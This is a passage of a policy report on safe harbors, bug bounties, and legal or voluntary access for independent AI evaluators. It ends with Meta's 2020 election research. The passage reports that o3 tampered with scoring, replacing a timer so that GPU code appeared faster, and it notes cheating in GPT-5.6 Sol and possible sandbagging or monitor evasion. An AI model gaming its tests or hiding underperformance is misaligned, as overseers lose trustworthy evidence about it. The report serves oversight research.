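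Disclose.io thinks the bills could make such work harder, because a developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse an ambiguous request. Disclose.io says this is an inference, and developers were already refusing such requests. Connecticut's law is the most careful, because it defines a cyberattack as unauthorised access, which excludes tests that the system's owner has approved.

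### What developers promise now

OpenAI was the first developer to act on the 2024 proposal. After reading a draft, it extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found it unclear which activities this covered. A year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection.

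Since then, developers have mostly widened their bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. In March OpenAI (2026) launched a bounty for safety problems that are not ordinary security holes. It covers attacks in which hidden text takes over someone's AI agent and makes it leak private data, if they work at least half the time. It also covers ways to evade account bans, but excludes general jailbreaks. SecurityWeek reported that the programme follows the rules of OpenAI's security bounty, with several additions.

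OpenAI invites jailbreaks only in private campaigns on particular dangers. It chooses the participants in its biology bounty from a pool of applicants, and those chosen sign a nondisclosure agreement. So researchers still need the developer's permission in one of the most sensitive areas of testing.

In its bug bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who make a good-faith effort to find and disclose vulnerabilities. Anthropic decides who has done so in its "sole determination". Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations are out of scope, though Anthropic invites people to report safety issues by email. The disclosure policy it closed the same month expressly excluded "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" (Anthropic, 2026). The new wording is friendlier, but model safety researchers are still outside the programme that offers this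 legal protection.

The policy also gives Anthropic some control over publication. Anthropic supports researchers' right to disclose flaws and says it wants only to coordinate the timing, but it requires researchers to tell nobody about a flaw until they have its written confirmation. The policy sets no deadline for that confirmation, whereas the 2024 proposal would normally let researchers publish after 90 days. If Anthropic never replied, a researcher would have to choose between staying silent and losing the protection.

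The most complete published terms come from HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies. In January 2026 it launched a standard safe harbor for AI research that its customers can adopt. It covers testing for unintended outcomes as well as security flaws. A company that adopts the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* exempts researchers from conflicting terms of service and promises not to sue or report them, even for bypassing its technical safeguards. Under HackerOne's guidance, the company may not decide alone what counts as good faith or withdraw protection retroactively.

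Companies have to opt in to these terms, whereas the older terms for security research are on by default for new programmes. Adopting them does not widen a programme's scope, so a company can display the badge and still exclude the model that researchers most want to test. HackerOne lists Anthropic among the organisations that use its services, but the AI safe harbor field is blank in its record of Anthropic's May policy.

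| | Covers jailbreaks and harmful answers | Promise not to sue | Protection from account bans | Who judges good faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues' proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes, through independent approval or appeal | Not the company alone |
| HackerOne's AI terms | Yes, on systems the company includes | Yes | Not mentioned, though the company waives conflicting terms | Company and researcher together, guided by best practice |
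| Anthropic's bounty policy, May 2026 | No | Yes, for security flaws | Not mentioned | Anthropic |

Evaluators with a contract can negotiate their own protection. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests writing a safe harbor into the agreement, listing the protected activities and the circumstances in which protection ends. It also proposes a procedure for when a court or government demands the evaluator's records. Negotiating these terms makes agreements slower and more expensive to reach, and it doesn't protect researchers with ordinary accounts.

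### Getting flaws to the people who can fix them

A researcher who is protected from lawsuits may still not know where to send a finding. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a proposal by 34 authors to fix this. Longpre and Appel write that many researchers report nothing, or tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. A prompt that defeats one model often defeats others.

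They propose a standard report that names the system, gives the time of the test, describes the flaw, explains how to reproduce it and lists the policies it violates. If the flaw is a bad answer, the report should also state how often it appears. Otherwise a developer that tries the prompt once and gets a harmless reply may wrongly conclude that the report was mistaken.

Researchers would send these reports to a new Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass them to every affected company, including businesses that had built products on another company's model. This would also leave a record outside the developer, making it harder for a company to hide an unwelcome finding. But more people would learn about a flaw before it was fixed, and a single leak could endanger every affected system.

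Longpre and Appel also want developers to accept anonymous reports. Anonymity would help people who fear retaliation, but it may not fully protect them. A report has to include the prompts that caused the problem, and a developer that keeps logs could search them for the account that sent those prompts. Anonymous reporters would therefore still need a promise that the developer won't ban them.

### Could attackers hide behind a safe harbor?

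The legal half of the proposal protects people based on what they did, so nobody has to decide in advance who is a real researcher. It offers criminals very little. Someone who used a jailbreak to commit fraud and never reported it has broken the rules and gets no protection, and criminal law still applies.

The technical half is harder to defend because a company has to deal with a suspicious account while the testing is still going on, often before anyone has reported anything. Suppose a developer suspends 100,000 accounts for sending jailbreaks, and 100 of them belong to researchers. All 100 researchers appeal, as do 999 (1%) of the other users. If reviewers judge 95% of each group correctly, they reinstate 95 researchers and about 50 other users, so roughly a third of the reinstated accounts don't belong to researchers.

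That drawback may be acceptable for rude language or copied film characters, but it probably isn't for help with a biological weapon. This is a good reason for OpenAI to choose its biology testers individually.

Approval in advance would reduce mistakes, because universities know who their researchers are. But researchers would again need permission, from the university instead of the company. It also favours people who belong to institutions. Southen, an artist working outside a university, might not have passed screening that would satisfy a developer. Appeals are fairer to people like him, but they would let more attackers through.

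### What a company's promise is worth

A developer can withdraw a voluntary promise. Anthropic reserves the right to change its policy at any time, although vulnerabilities already disclosed stay under the old version. HackerOne's terms cover research reported while a company's programme is active, so a researcher six months into a study with nothing yet to report would be in a weak position if the company withdrew.

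A company's promise to allow research has some legal value even if the company can revoke it. A company that had publicly authorised certain testing in writing would struggle to persuade a judge that the same testing was unauthorised access. The promise gives researchers less protection against a ban, because the company can close an account before the researcher can object.

The promise also binds only the company that makes it. A film studio could still sue over images that a researcher generated, and prosecutors could still bring charges. In some places, knowingly asking a model for certain illegal images is a crime whatever the purpose. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to publish clear guidelines for such testing and, where appropriate, to create a safe harbor from criminal liability, which may require legislation. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), Klyman,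 Kapoor and Longpre note that Congress already encourages bug bounties and protections for security research but has not done the same for AI safety research.

### Protection without deeper access

A safe harbor lets a researcher study a model without the developer choosing the topic, paying for the work or approving the results, as long as the disclosure rules have a firm deadline. It also costs far less than an embedded team and can protect thousands of people at once.

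Legal protection covers only the access researchers already have. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that good red teaming often requires token probabilities, a version of the model without safety training, and a model that doesn't change during the study. They therefore describe their technical safe harbor as a precondition for broader and more independent research, including research with deeper access.

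The value of a safe harbor therefore depends on how much a researcher can learn from queries, and the blind audits showed that this varies greatly with the question. With full protection, Southen could have kept testing Midjourney for copied images, since the images were the evidence. But a safe harbor would not have let an outsider trace reward-seeking through o3's training, because the outsider would still have needed OpenAI to provide the checkpoints.

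## The case for access by right, which the developer cannot withdraw

No law obliged OpenAI to provide those checkpoints. The other arrangements described so far are also voluntary, and a developer can let credits lapse, close an account, rewrite a safe harbor or ask an embedded team to leave. Some critics conclude that researchers may produce useful work with such access but can't use it to hold a company to account, so these critics want a legal right of access.

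### The argument from revocability

An evaluator is most useful to the public when it finds something the company would rather hide, but the company then has the most reason to end the evaluator's access. Even if the company never does so, evaluators who know it could may drop an awkward line of inquiry or soften a conclusion. In METR's risk assessment of early 2026, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, any of the companies could have withdrawn partway through for any reason. Their participation is to their credit, but it is weak evidence of what they would do if they expected a damaging finding.

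Withdrawals of access could distort what the public reads. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 evaluations concern a developer with a serious problem, and developers cut short half of those 100 but only 5% of the other 900. Of the 905 finished reports, 50 (5.5%) would concern a developer with a serious problem, so such problems would look about half as common as they are. Of the 95 evaluations cut short, 50 (53%) would concern such a developer. News that a developer had ended an evaluation would therefore be a serious warning, but only if the evaluator was free to announce it.

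Gyges applies the argument to METR, whose staff know that Anthropic can remove them if they don't "play nice". Companies cannot opt out of oversight that the law requires. Gyges also thinks METR is too small to record what Anthropic is doing, let alone check it. METR has about 35 employees, few of whom work directly on evaluations, while Anthropic has thousands of staff and millions of users. Anthropic could at least have signed a legal agreement giving an auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish.

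Anthropic has already changed METR's terms once, in METR's favour. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's August report under an arrangement that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto, and it gave up its veto over the embedded team's work. But it could ask for the veto back in a future agreement, and METR's only alternative to accepting might be to leave.

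Expelling METR would hurt Anthropic, however, because it would worry investors. In October Anthropic was preparing a stock market flotation that would probably value it at more than $2 trillion, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), and it was under pressure to reassure investors about safety. That pressure protects METR against a public expulsion, but much less against slow answers to its requests or a narrower agreement next year, which few investors would notice.

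### How bank examiners differ

Anthropic, quoted by IT之家, bases its comparison with bank supervision on the idea that outsiders try to spot danger early when a bank's risk-taking could threaten the public. Bank examiners and METR's team may do similar daily work, since both have desks in the building and can use internal systems, but their legal positions are very different, as US law on national banks shows.

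| | Examiner at a US national bank | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them? | The Comptroller of the Currency, a federal official | METR, at Anthropic's invitation |
| What can they demand? | A thorough examination of all the bank's affairs, with officers questioned under oath | Nothing by law; Anthropic gives them roughly the access its own risk team has |
| What if the company refuses? | Court-enforceable orders, fines and removal of executives | Bad publicity |
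| Who reads the findings? | The regulator and the bank, in confidence | The public, after redactions |

Corruptly obstructing a bank examination is also a federal crime, with a maximum sentence of five years. Gyges overstates this slightly in writing that bank regulators "will send bank employees to prison", since prosecutors and courts do that. Gyges's main point still holds, because a bank that shuts out its examiners faces penalties and Anthropic would not.

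METR has the advantage in the last row. Bank examiners' reports are confidential, so the public rarely learns what they found at a particular bank. METR publishes its assessments and can say whether it thinks a redaction was justified. But publicity is METR's only sanction, whereas an examiner can force a bank to change without telling the public.

The objection about staff numbers is less persuasive. In 2012 the New York Times reported that about 110 federal examiners and other regulatory staff worked inside JPMorgan Chase, which then had around 260,000 employees. That is about one for every 2,400 employees, a ratio METR's six people would match at a company of about 14,000. And those 110 people did not prevent the "London Whale" trades, which cost the bank more than $6 billion that year.

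Legal authority also achieves little if nobody uses it. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings against it when it failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix the problems. A right of access would likewise need somebody willing to act on what the examiners found.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Bank examiners can question staff without the bank's approval. Evaluators at an AI company depend on what employees feel free to tell them, and a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised doubts about how freely employees can speak.

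According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, allegedly for sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. On October 8 the three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published an open letter to the company's oversight bodies denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. OpenAI defended the dismissals the next day.

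OpenAI said an investigation found that the researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). It gave no further details of what they had done.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

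The public evidence does not show who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee with permission to talk to an evaluator can still share something the permission doesn't cover. The evidence also does not show that OpenAI was trying to suppress METR's findings. METR had published its report on the attack in late August, more than a month before the dismissals became public.

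The episode shows that OpenAI decides what its staff may tell an evaluator, and that people can lose their jobs in a dispute over it. A colleague who read both accounts might reasonably decide to say less to METR, even if OpenAI was justified. The three researchers feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. No public measure exists of whether this happened, and one would be hard to produce because an evaluator can't count the conversations that employees avoided.

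*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic has told its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This invitation is clearer than OpenAI's list of pre-approved staff for Apollo Research, but it is still company policy. California's frontier AI law protects safety staff from retaliation if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it does not cover reports to private evaluators. A researcher who took the same concern to METR would need another law, or the company itself, to protect them.

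### Access that the law already provides

The clearest legal right to examine an AI model is in the European Union's AI Act. Article 92 allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model if the information from the company is insufficient or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, so this right has had little time to produce findings.

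#### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, goes further by committing companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they look for evaluators early and can't find any. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search.

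Signatories also agree to give outside evaluators free access, after release, to the model's most capable version, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who test and publish responsibly. These commitments cover much of what Longpre and colleagues asked for in their safe harbor proposal, and provide deeper access than they could assume.

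The code is voluntary, however, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. The Act still requires Meta to evaluate its riskiest models, but it may choose another way to comply. Even when a developer has promised access under the code, it chooses which qualified evaluators receive it.

#### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

European law already gives academics a way to study large online platforms without the company choosing them. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. A researcher applies to a national regulator called a digital services coordinator. The final decision belongs to the coordinator in the country where the platform has its European base, which is Ireland for many of the largest platforms.

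The coordinator checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, has disclosed who is funding the work and can keep the data secure. The data must be necessary for studying a systemic risk in the EU or the platform's efforts to reduce one. Applicants must also promise to publish their results free of charge. If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a formal request for the data. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, because it does not have the data or because sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the coordinator decides.

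EU lawmakers adopted the Digital Services Act in October 2022, but its detailed rules on access for vetted researchers came into force only on October 29, 2025. The act also gives researchers a simpler right, to data that is already public on a platform, and this has had a clearer effect. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data.

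Article 40 has limited use for studying AI models. It applies to an AI company only for services that the Commission has designated, and it was written for platforms' data, so researchers cannot count on it to get weights or training checkpoints. But it shows that a law can let someone other than the company being studied decide who gets access.

#### State laws in the US

California's law requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to summarise those parties' involvement when they release a new frontier model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Readers can therefore learn whether an outsider examined a model, but the law does not give any outsider the right to examine one. Before passing the bill, legislators removed a requirement for annual independent audits starting in 2030.

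New York's law sets up an office for frontier AI within the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. The office relies mainly on the statements and incident reports that developers must file, and does not work inside the companies as the department's bank examiners do.

### Government testing bodies

The UK AI Security Institute has much of the expertise that a regulator would need. It ran the sandbagging game described earlier and tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. But the British government set it up in 2023 without statutory powers, and it has relied on developers to provide models voluntarily.

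Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has also tested models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these in August 2024, when the center was called the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it and shifted its emphasis towards national security and American competitiveness. So its priorities can change with the administration, as well as with what the companies will accept.

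The US government has shown little interest in a legal right of access. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that the White House favours letting the industry police itself. An official told Curi that the companies have the most expertise and are free to slow down their own models if they are so worried. Henry Papadatos, director of the safety group SaferAI, replied that the companies' efforts are good but depend only on their goodwill, which he does not think is enough.

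Developers may find voluntary testing harder to refuse than the word "voluntary" suggests. The US government can put pressure on them in other ways, such as the licence requirement it imposed on some of Anthropic's models in June 2026. A company that expects to need a licence has a reason to cooperate with government testers. But outsiders can't see how much this pressure affects developers' decisions, and the government can stop applying it whenever its priorities change.

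| Source of access | Who gets it | Is it binding? | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission and experts it appoints | Yes | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU code of practice | Evaluators the developer selects | Voluntary to join | It must show compliance with the Act another way |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Researchers approved by a regulator | Yes, for designated services | Fine of up to 6% of turnover |
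| California's frontier AI law | Nobody; it requires disclosure | Yes | No penalty for refusing access, only for failing to disclose |
| UK and US testing bodies | Government staff | By agreement | No fixed penalty |

### Levels of audit assurance

A reader who hears that somebody "audited" a model can't tell whether the auditor questioned it for a week or spent a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make this clear. At the lowest, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time with some non-public information, and still take a good deal on trust. At the levels in between, they have more access and depend less on the company's word. At the highest, they verify the company's claims continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. The proposal makes the first level a baseline for frontier developers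 and the second a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

The levels describe how much confidence an audit can support, and a company could agree to any of them voluntarily. But revocable access becomes a bigger problem at higher levels. A developer can't do much to a short audit after it is over, but under continuous verification, a company that planned to deceive its auditors could send them away first. The highest level therefore needs a law, a treaty or a contract that the company can't easily leave. Even a contract that only required the company to announce an early termination and give reasons would prevent it from ending an audit quietly.

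### Would a legal right produce better findings?

A right of access does little for people who don't know what to look for. Regulators would have to compete with AI companies for staff, and a small agency might do worse than METR. But the UK government's institute has recruited capable evaluators, and the AI Act lets the Commission appoint outside experts. A state could hold the legal right and have a university or a nonprofit do the testing.

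Laws also change slowly, while the methods for testing AI are still poor. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations fail to measure how often models create software vulnerabilities or how much their responses vary. If a law specified today's tests, companies would have a reason to train their models to pass them and little reason to pay for better ones.

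Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, wrote in a personal capacity that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). In her view, researchers have no agreed way to test whether a more capable model would work against the people who control it. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to do well on the test. She also considers companies' public claims about this risk too vague to confirm or disprove.

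METR's position is easy to confuse with hers. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that its priority was to develop the science of evaluations, and that nobody should regard its early pilots with GPT-4 and Claude as audits. METR was describing its own work there, not claiming that the science is too young for anybody to conduct a formal audit.

Cotra's argument is also more compatible with legal access than it first appears. She wants outsiders to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy what works, scientists outside the industry could form their own views, and everyone could judge whether the evaluators did a good job. For this, investigators would need at least as much access as auditors do. Cotra also thinks the industry will probably need shared technical standards, enforced uniformly and across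 borders. A law could require access now without prescribing methods, so that evaluators report their evidence without having to declare that a company has passed.

Access by right is harder to reconcile with protecting secrets. Every regulator that holds a developer's documents is another place they could leak from. Bank supervisors deal with this problem by keeping what they see confidential. An AI regulator could do the same, but then the public would have to trust the regulator much as it now has to trust the company. When Anthropic removed evidence from METR's October assessment, it said the aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A regulator with a right to see that evidence might have the same reason not to publish it.

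A government that uses a company's models, or hopes the company will build its next data centre in the country, may not welcome a damaging finding either. Article 40 reduces this risk more than direct testing by the state does. The regulator decides whether researchers qualify and need the data, but the researchers choose the question and have to publish what they find.

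## Does choosing who gets access, and to what, skew the evidence?

When researchers need an AI developer's permission, the developer can influence who takes part and what they study, and can choose the model and the deadline. These choices can mislead the public even if every researcher reports honestly.

| What the developer chooses | How this could mislead readers | What outsiders could look for |
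|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Groups whose methods tend to miss problems get more of the access | Differences between accepted and rejected applicants |
| Models | Outsiders test the models likely to do well and never see the others | Released models with no outside evaluation |
| Questions | Evidence builds up on comfortable topics, while awkward ones stay unexamined | Statements of scope, and lists of refused requests |
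| Time | Testers miss whatever takes longer to find | Start and end dates, and tests the evaluators could not run |

### How honest reports can mislead

Suppose 200 qualified groups want to test a model that has a serious flaw. Half use a method that finds the flaw 60% of the time, and half use one that finds it 20% of the time. If the developer admitted 100 groups at random, about 40 would report the flaw. If it favored the weaker method, and chose 75 groups that use it and 25 that use the stronger one, only about 30 would. This could happen even if no group altered its findings to please the company and the company sincerely believed that the weaker method was the more rigorous one.

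*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) discusses "industrial selection", in which a company supports scientists whose views and practices suit it, then lets them work without interference. The effect can grow over the years because funding helps those scientists publish and win promotion, which gives their methods more prestige.

Outsiders could detect bias in a company's choice of researchers by comparing those it accepted with those it turned away, but often they can't see whom it accepted. Brundage and colleagues note that Google DeepMind frequently mentions outside assessments without naming the people or organisations that did them.

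Limits on which questions are studied are easier to spot, provided the evaluator states the scope. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the risks from automating AI research, and said at the start that it covered only that section. But someone who hears only that METR reviewed the report may assume it checked the rest too. Outsiders may not notice limits on which models are studied, because they may not know that an internal model exists.

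### METR's list of evaluations

METR's website lists its model evaluation reports and marks each one "Partnership" or "No company involvement". In autumn 2026 it listed 15 reports, 12 of them partnerships. Seven of the 12 cover only OpenAI's models, three cover only Anthropic's, and two cover both companies'. The three reports without company involvement are all from the first half of 2025 and cover models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. These Chinese models have open weights, so METR could test them without asking anyone for access.

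The list does not show that METR examines closed models only when their developers agree. It is incomplete. In a progress report, METR (2025) said it had evaluated Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, xAI's Grok 4 and two Claude 4 models, none of which has an entry. METR also says it occasionally evaluates models after release without the developer's involvement.

The list also doesn't show that partners get more favorable reports. METR recorded its highest rate of detected cheating in a partner's model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Three reports on older Chinese models are too few for a comparison, and those models differ too much from the partners' models.

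The list leaves out evaluations that METR proposed and a developer refused, and any that stopped without a report. Readers can't tell from it whether Google, for example, ever turned METR down.

All four reports since July 2025 are partnerships. Kimi K3, the strong open-weight model that Moonshot released in July 2026, has no entry. METR has a small staff and may reasonably prefer to spend its time on unreleased models that few others can see. But that preference would let developers' offers influence what METR studies in depth, even when it could study another model without permission.

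### What evaluators can do in the time they get

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 lasted 15 days, according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*. If those were calendar days, they included at most 11 working days, about half of the 20 given as appropriate for most evaluations in the EU's code of practice. METR tested earlier checkpoints of the models, and OpenAI shared some of its internal results and helped METR interpret them.

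This was enough to find that the model o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of all its attempts, and much more often on some tasks. When asked to make a piece of GPU code run faster, o3 instead tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by replacing the timer with one that recorded an impossibly short time.

METR found nothing in o3's outputs to suggest that the model was deliberately underperforming, but warned that such behaviour might not show in outputs. Detecting it reliably would probably require access to the model's internal reasoning. METR also thought that tests of a fully trained model could support only limited assurances about safety.

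Other evaluators, including those who tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, have had less time, and Charnock and colleagues say that even three weeks is usually too short to design new tests. A short deadline can also hurt the developer, because evaluators may not have time to discover that an alarming result came from a faulty test. But during a long evaluation, the company may change the model so much that the results no longer describe the version it releases.

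By June 2026, OpenAI was giving METR much more access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risks. OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents involving the model. METR's report doesn't give the number of days it had, so readers can't tell whether METR also got more time.

The extra access did not produce a clear measurement. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended on how METR treated cheating.

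| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Those scores may well be accurate and complete, but because METR's own test was inconclusive, its conclusion depended partly on evidence that OpenAI had chosen to provide.

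METR chose some of the limits itself. It focused on what the model could do rather than on alignment, because it thought capability was the more important limit on catastrophic risk for current models. It was also concerned that a future model with fewer visible faults might only have learned to evade monitoring, and more days would not have settled that. METR says nobody can check this in an ordinary test before release, because it requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

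### Meta's studies of the 2020 election

The best-documented case of a company working with outside researchers on its own product comes from social media. In 2020 Meta, then called Facebook, began a project with academics on how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US presidential election. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the academics on the team, which planned 17 papers. Meta paid for the studies and several of its employees were co-authors, but the academics took no money from the company.

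The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023, and three of them reported experiments on consenting users. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual feed with one that showed the newest posts first. The experiment in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* cut the content that 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. In the third experiment, about 23,000 users saw no reshared posts for three months, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). The changes greatly altered what people saw but had little measurable effect on their political attitudes.

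#### Independence by permission

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was an independent observer of the project. He attended more than 500 hours of meetings, conducted 41 interviews, and read emails and drafts. In his *Science* article, "Independence by Permission", he called the studies rigorous and trustworthy but said the project should not be a model for future collaborations between industry and universities. He explained his reasons to Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

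The academics had the final say on the design of the studies, the analysis and the wording. Meta could object on privacy or legal grounds, and it also influenced the project in less obvious ways:

- **Researchers.** The academics already had connections with Social Science One, a scheme for sharing Facebook data with universities. Wagner said one could argue that Meta had vetted them in advance.
- **Questions.** Some academics wanted to invent new versions of the feed and see whether these reduced polarization. Meta would not allow it, so they could only remove or rearrange existing features.
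- **Data.** The academics never held the raw data on individual users. They could check the code and watch Meta's staff run it.
- **Order.** Meta's researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments first. They had told Wagner that these were the papers least likely to show large effects.

Wagner was cautious about drawing conclusions from this order. The experiments were also the quickest to analyse and the easiest to publish in a leading journal, which would explain it equally well. But he pointed out that the team could have started with a comprehensive study of the information on Facebook.

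Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. In one incident that fits this description, researchers working on a paper asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used network data, because another team on the project was using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.

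There is also evidence in Meta's favour. Meta said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had full operational and intellectual independence. Columbia Journalism Review reported that several of the researchers, as well as Wagner, said Meta had supplied virtually all the data they requested and had not tried to influence the research. Whatever influence Meta had did not prevent publication of the fourth paper, which was unflattering to the company. It found substantial political segregation in the news people saw on Facebook and attributed part of it to the feed's algorithm, a claim disputed in a letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023).

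#### The feed that changed during the experiment

A more serious problem emerged in September 2024. Guess and colleagues had compared the newest-first feed with Facebook's usual algorithm from September 24 to December 23, 2020. During those weeks, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues' paper did not report these changes, according to *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024). The academics had registered their plan in advance, but the feed they used as a baseline changed during the experiment.

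Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect from a separate dataset of news links viewed on Facebook. From November 3, with 51 of the experiment's 91 days left, untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24%. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% smaller in the usual feed than in the newest-first feed.

By a rough calculation, the emergency changes could have nearly doubled the measured gap between the two feeds. If the newest-first feed's share of untrustworthy content is set at 100, the usual feed's share was 59.1, or 41% lower. If the emergency changes lowered that figure by 24%, it would have been about 78 without them (59.1 divided by 0.76), or about 22% lower than the newest-first feed's. The two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and the changes covered only part of the experiment, so the true figure could be quite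 different.

Meta replied that it had been transparent with the researchers about what it was doing at the time. Both the company and its academic partners said Meta had no control over the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The paper had warned that a different ranking system might have given different results. Holden Thorp, editor in chief of *Science*, said no correction was warranted, but the journal ran an editorial to inform readers of the concerns. *Science* published a correction to Guess and colleagues' paper that December.

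If Meta did tell the academics, they share the blame for what the paper left out. Bagchi and colleagues argue that a platform could change its feed to influence a study, and that the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes remain unknown. They do not show that Meta had that motive, and stopping election misinformation was reason enough to change the feed. They could check the paper's result only because Meta had released the second dataset, which it has not updated since 2022. AI researchers face a similar risk when they query a model over several months, because the company can change the model or its filters without telling them.

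#### Research without the platform's permission

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) later ran the kind of experiment that Meta had ruled out, but on X. They recruited 1,256 users during the 2024 campaign and used a browser extension to reorder their feeds for ten days. A language model picked out posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. According to AAAS's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation*, small changes in how many of these posts people saw measurably affected their feelings towards the opposing party.

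The contrast between this result and Meta's doesn't establish that needing permission produced the null findings, because the experiments covered different platforms and elections. Piccardi and colleagues also targeted hostile posts directly, while Meta's partners changed the feed in broader ways. But the contrast does show how restricting researchers' questions can limit what they learn. Nobody learned in 2020 whether a newly designed Facebook feed would have reduced hostility, because Meta did not let the academics try one.

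Statistical choices can matter as much as the choice of questions. Bak-Coleman and O'Connor's team point to another result from the election project, in which people who left the platform cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump. The *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if leaving had no effect, was 0.015, well below the usual limit of 0.05. After the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes, it rose to 0.076, and they treated the result as not significant. Meta's researchers had used a looser limit of 0.1 in a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being. This is weak evidence of interference, because the correction is good practice and the academics controlled the analysis. But readers who compare a company's studies of benefits with studies of harms may be comparing results held to different standards of proof.

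### Is there direct evidence about AI research?

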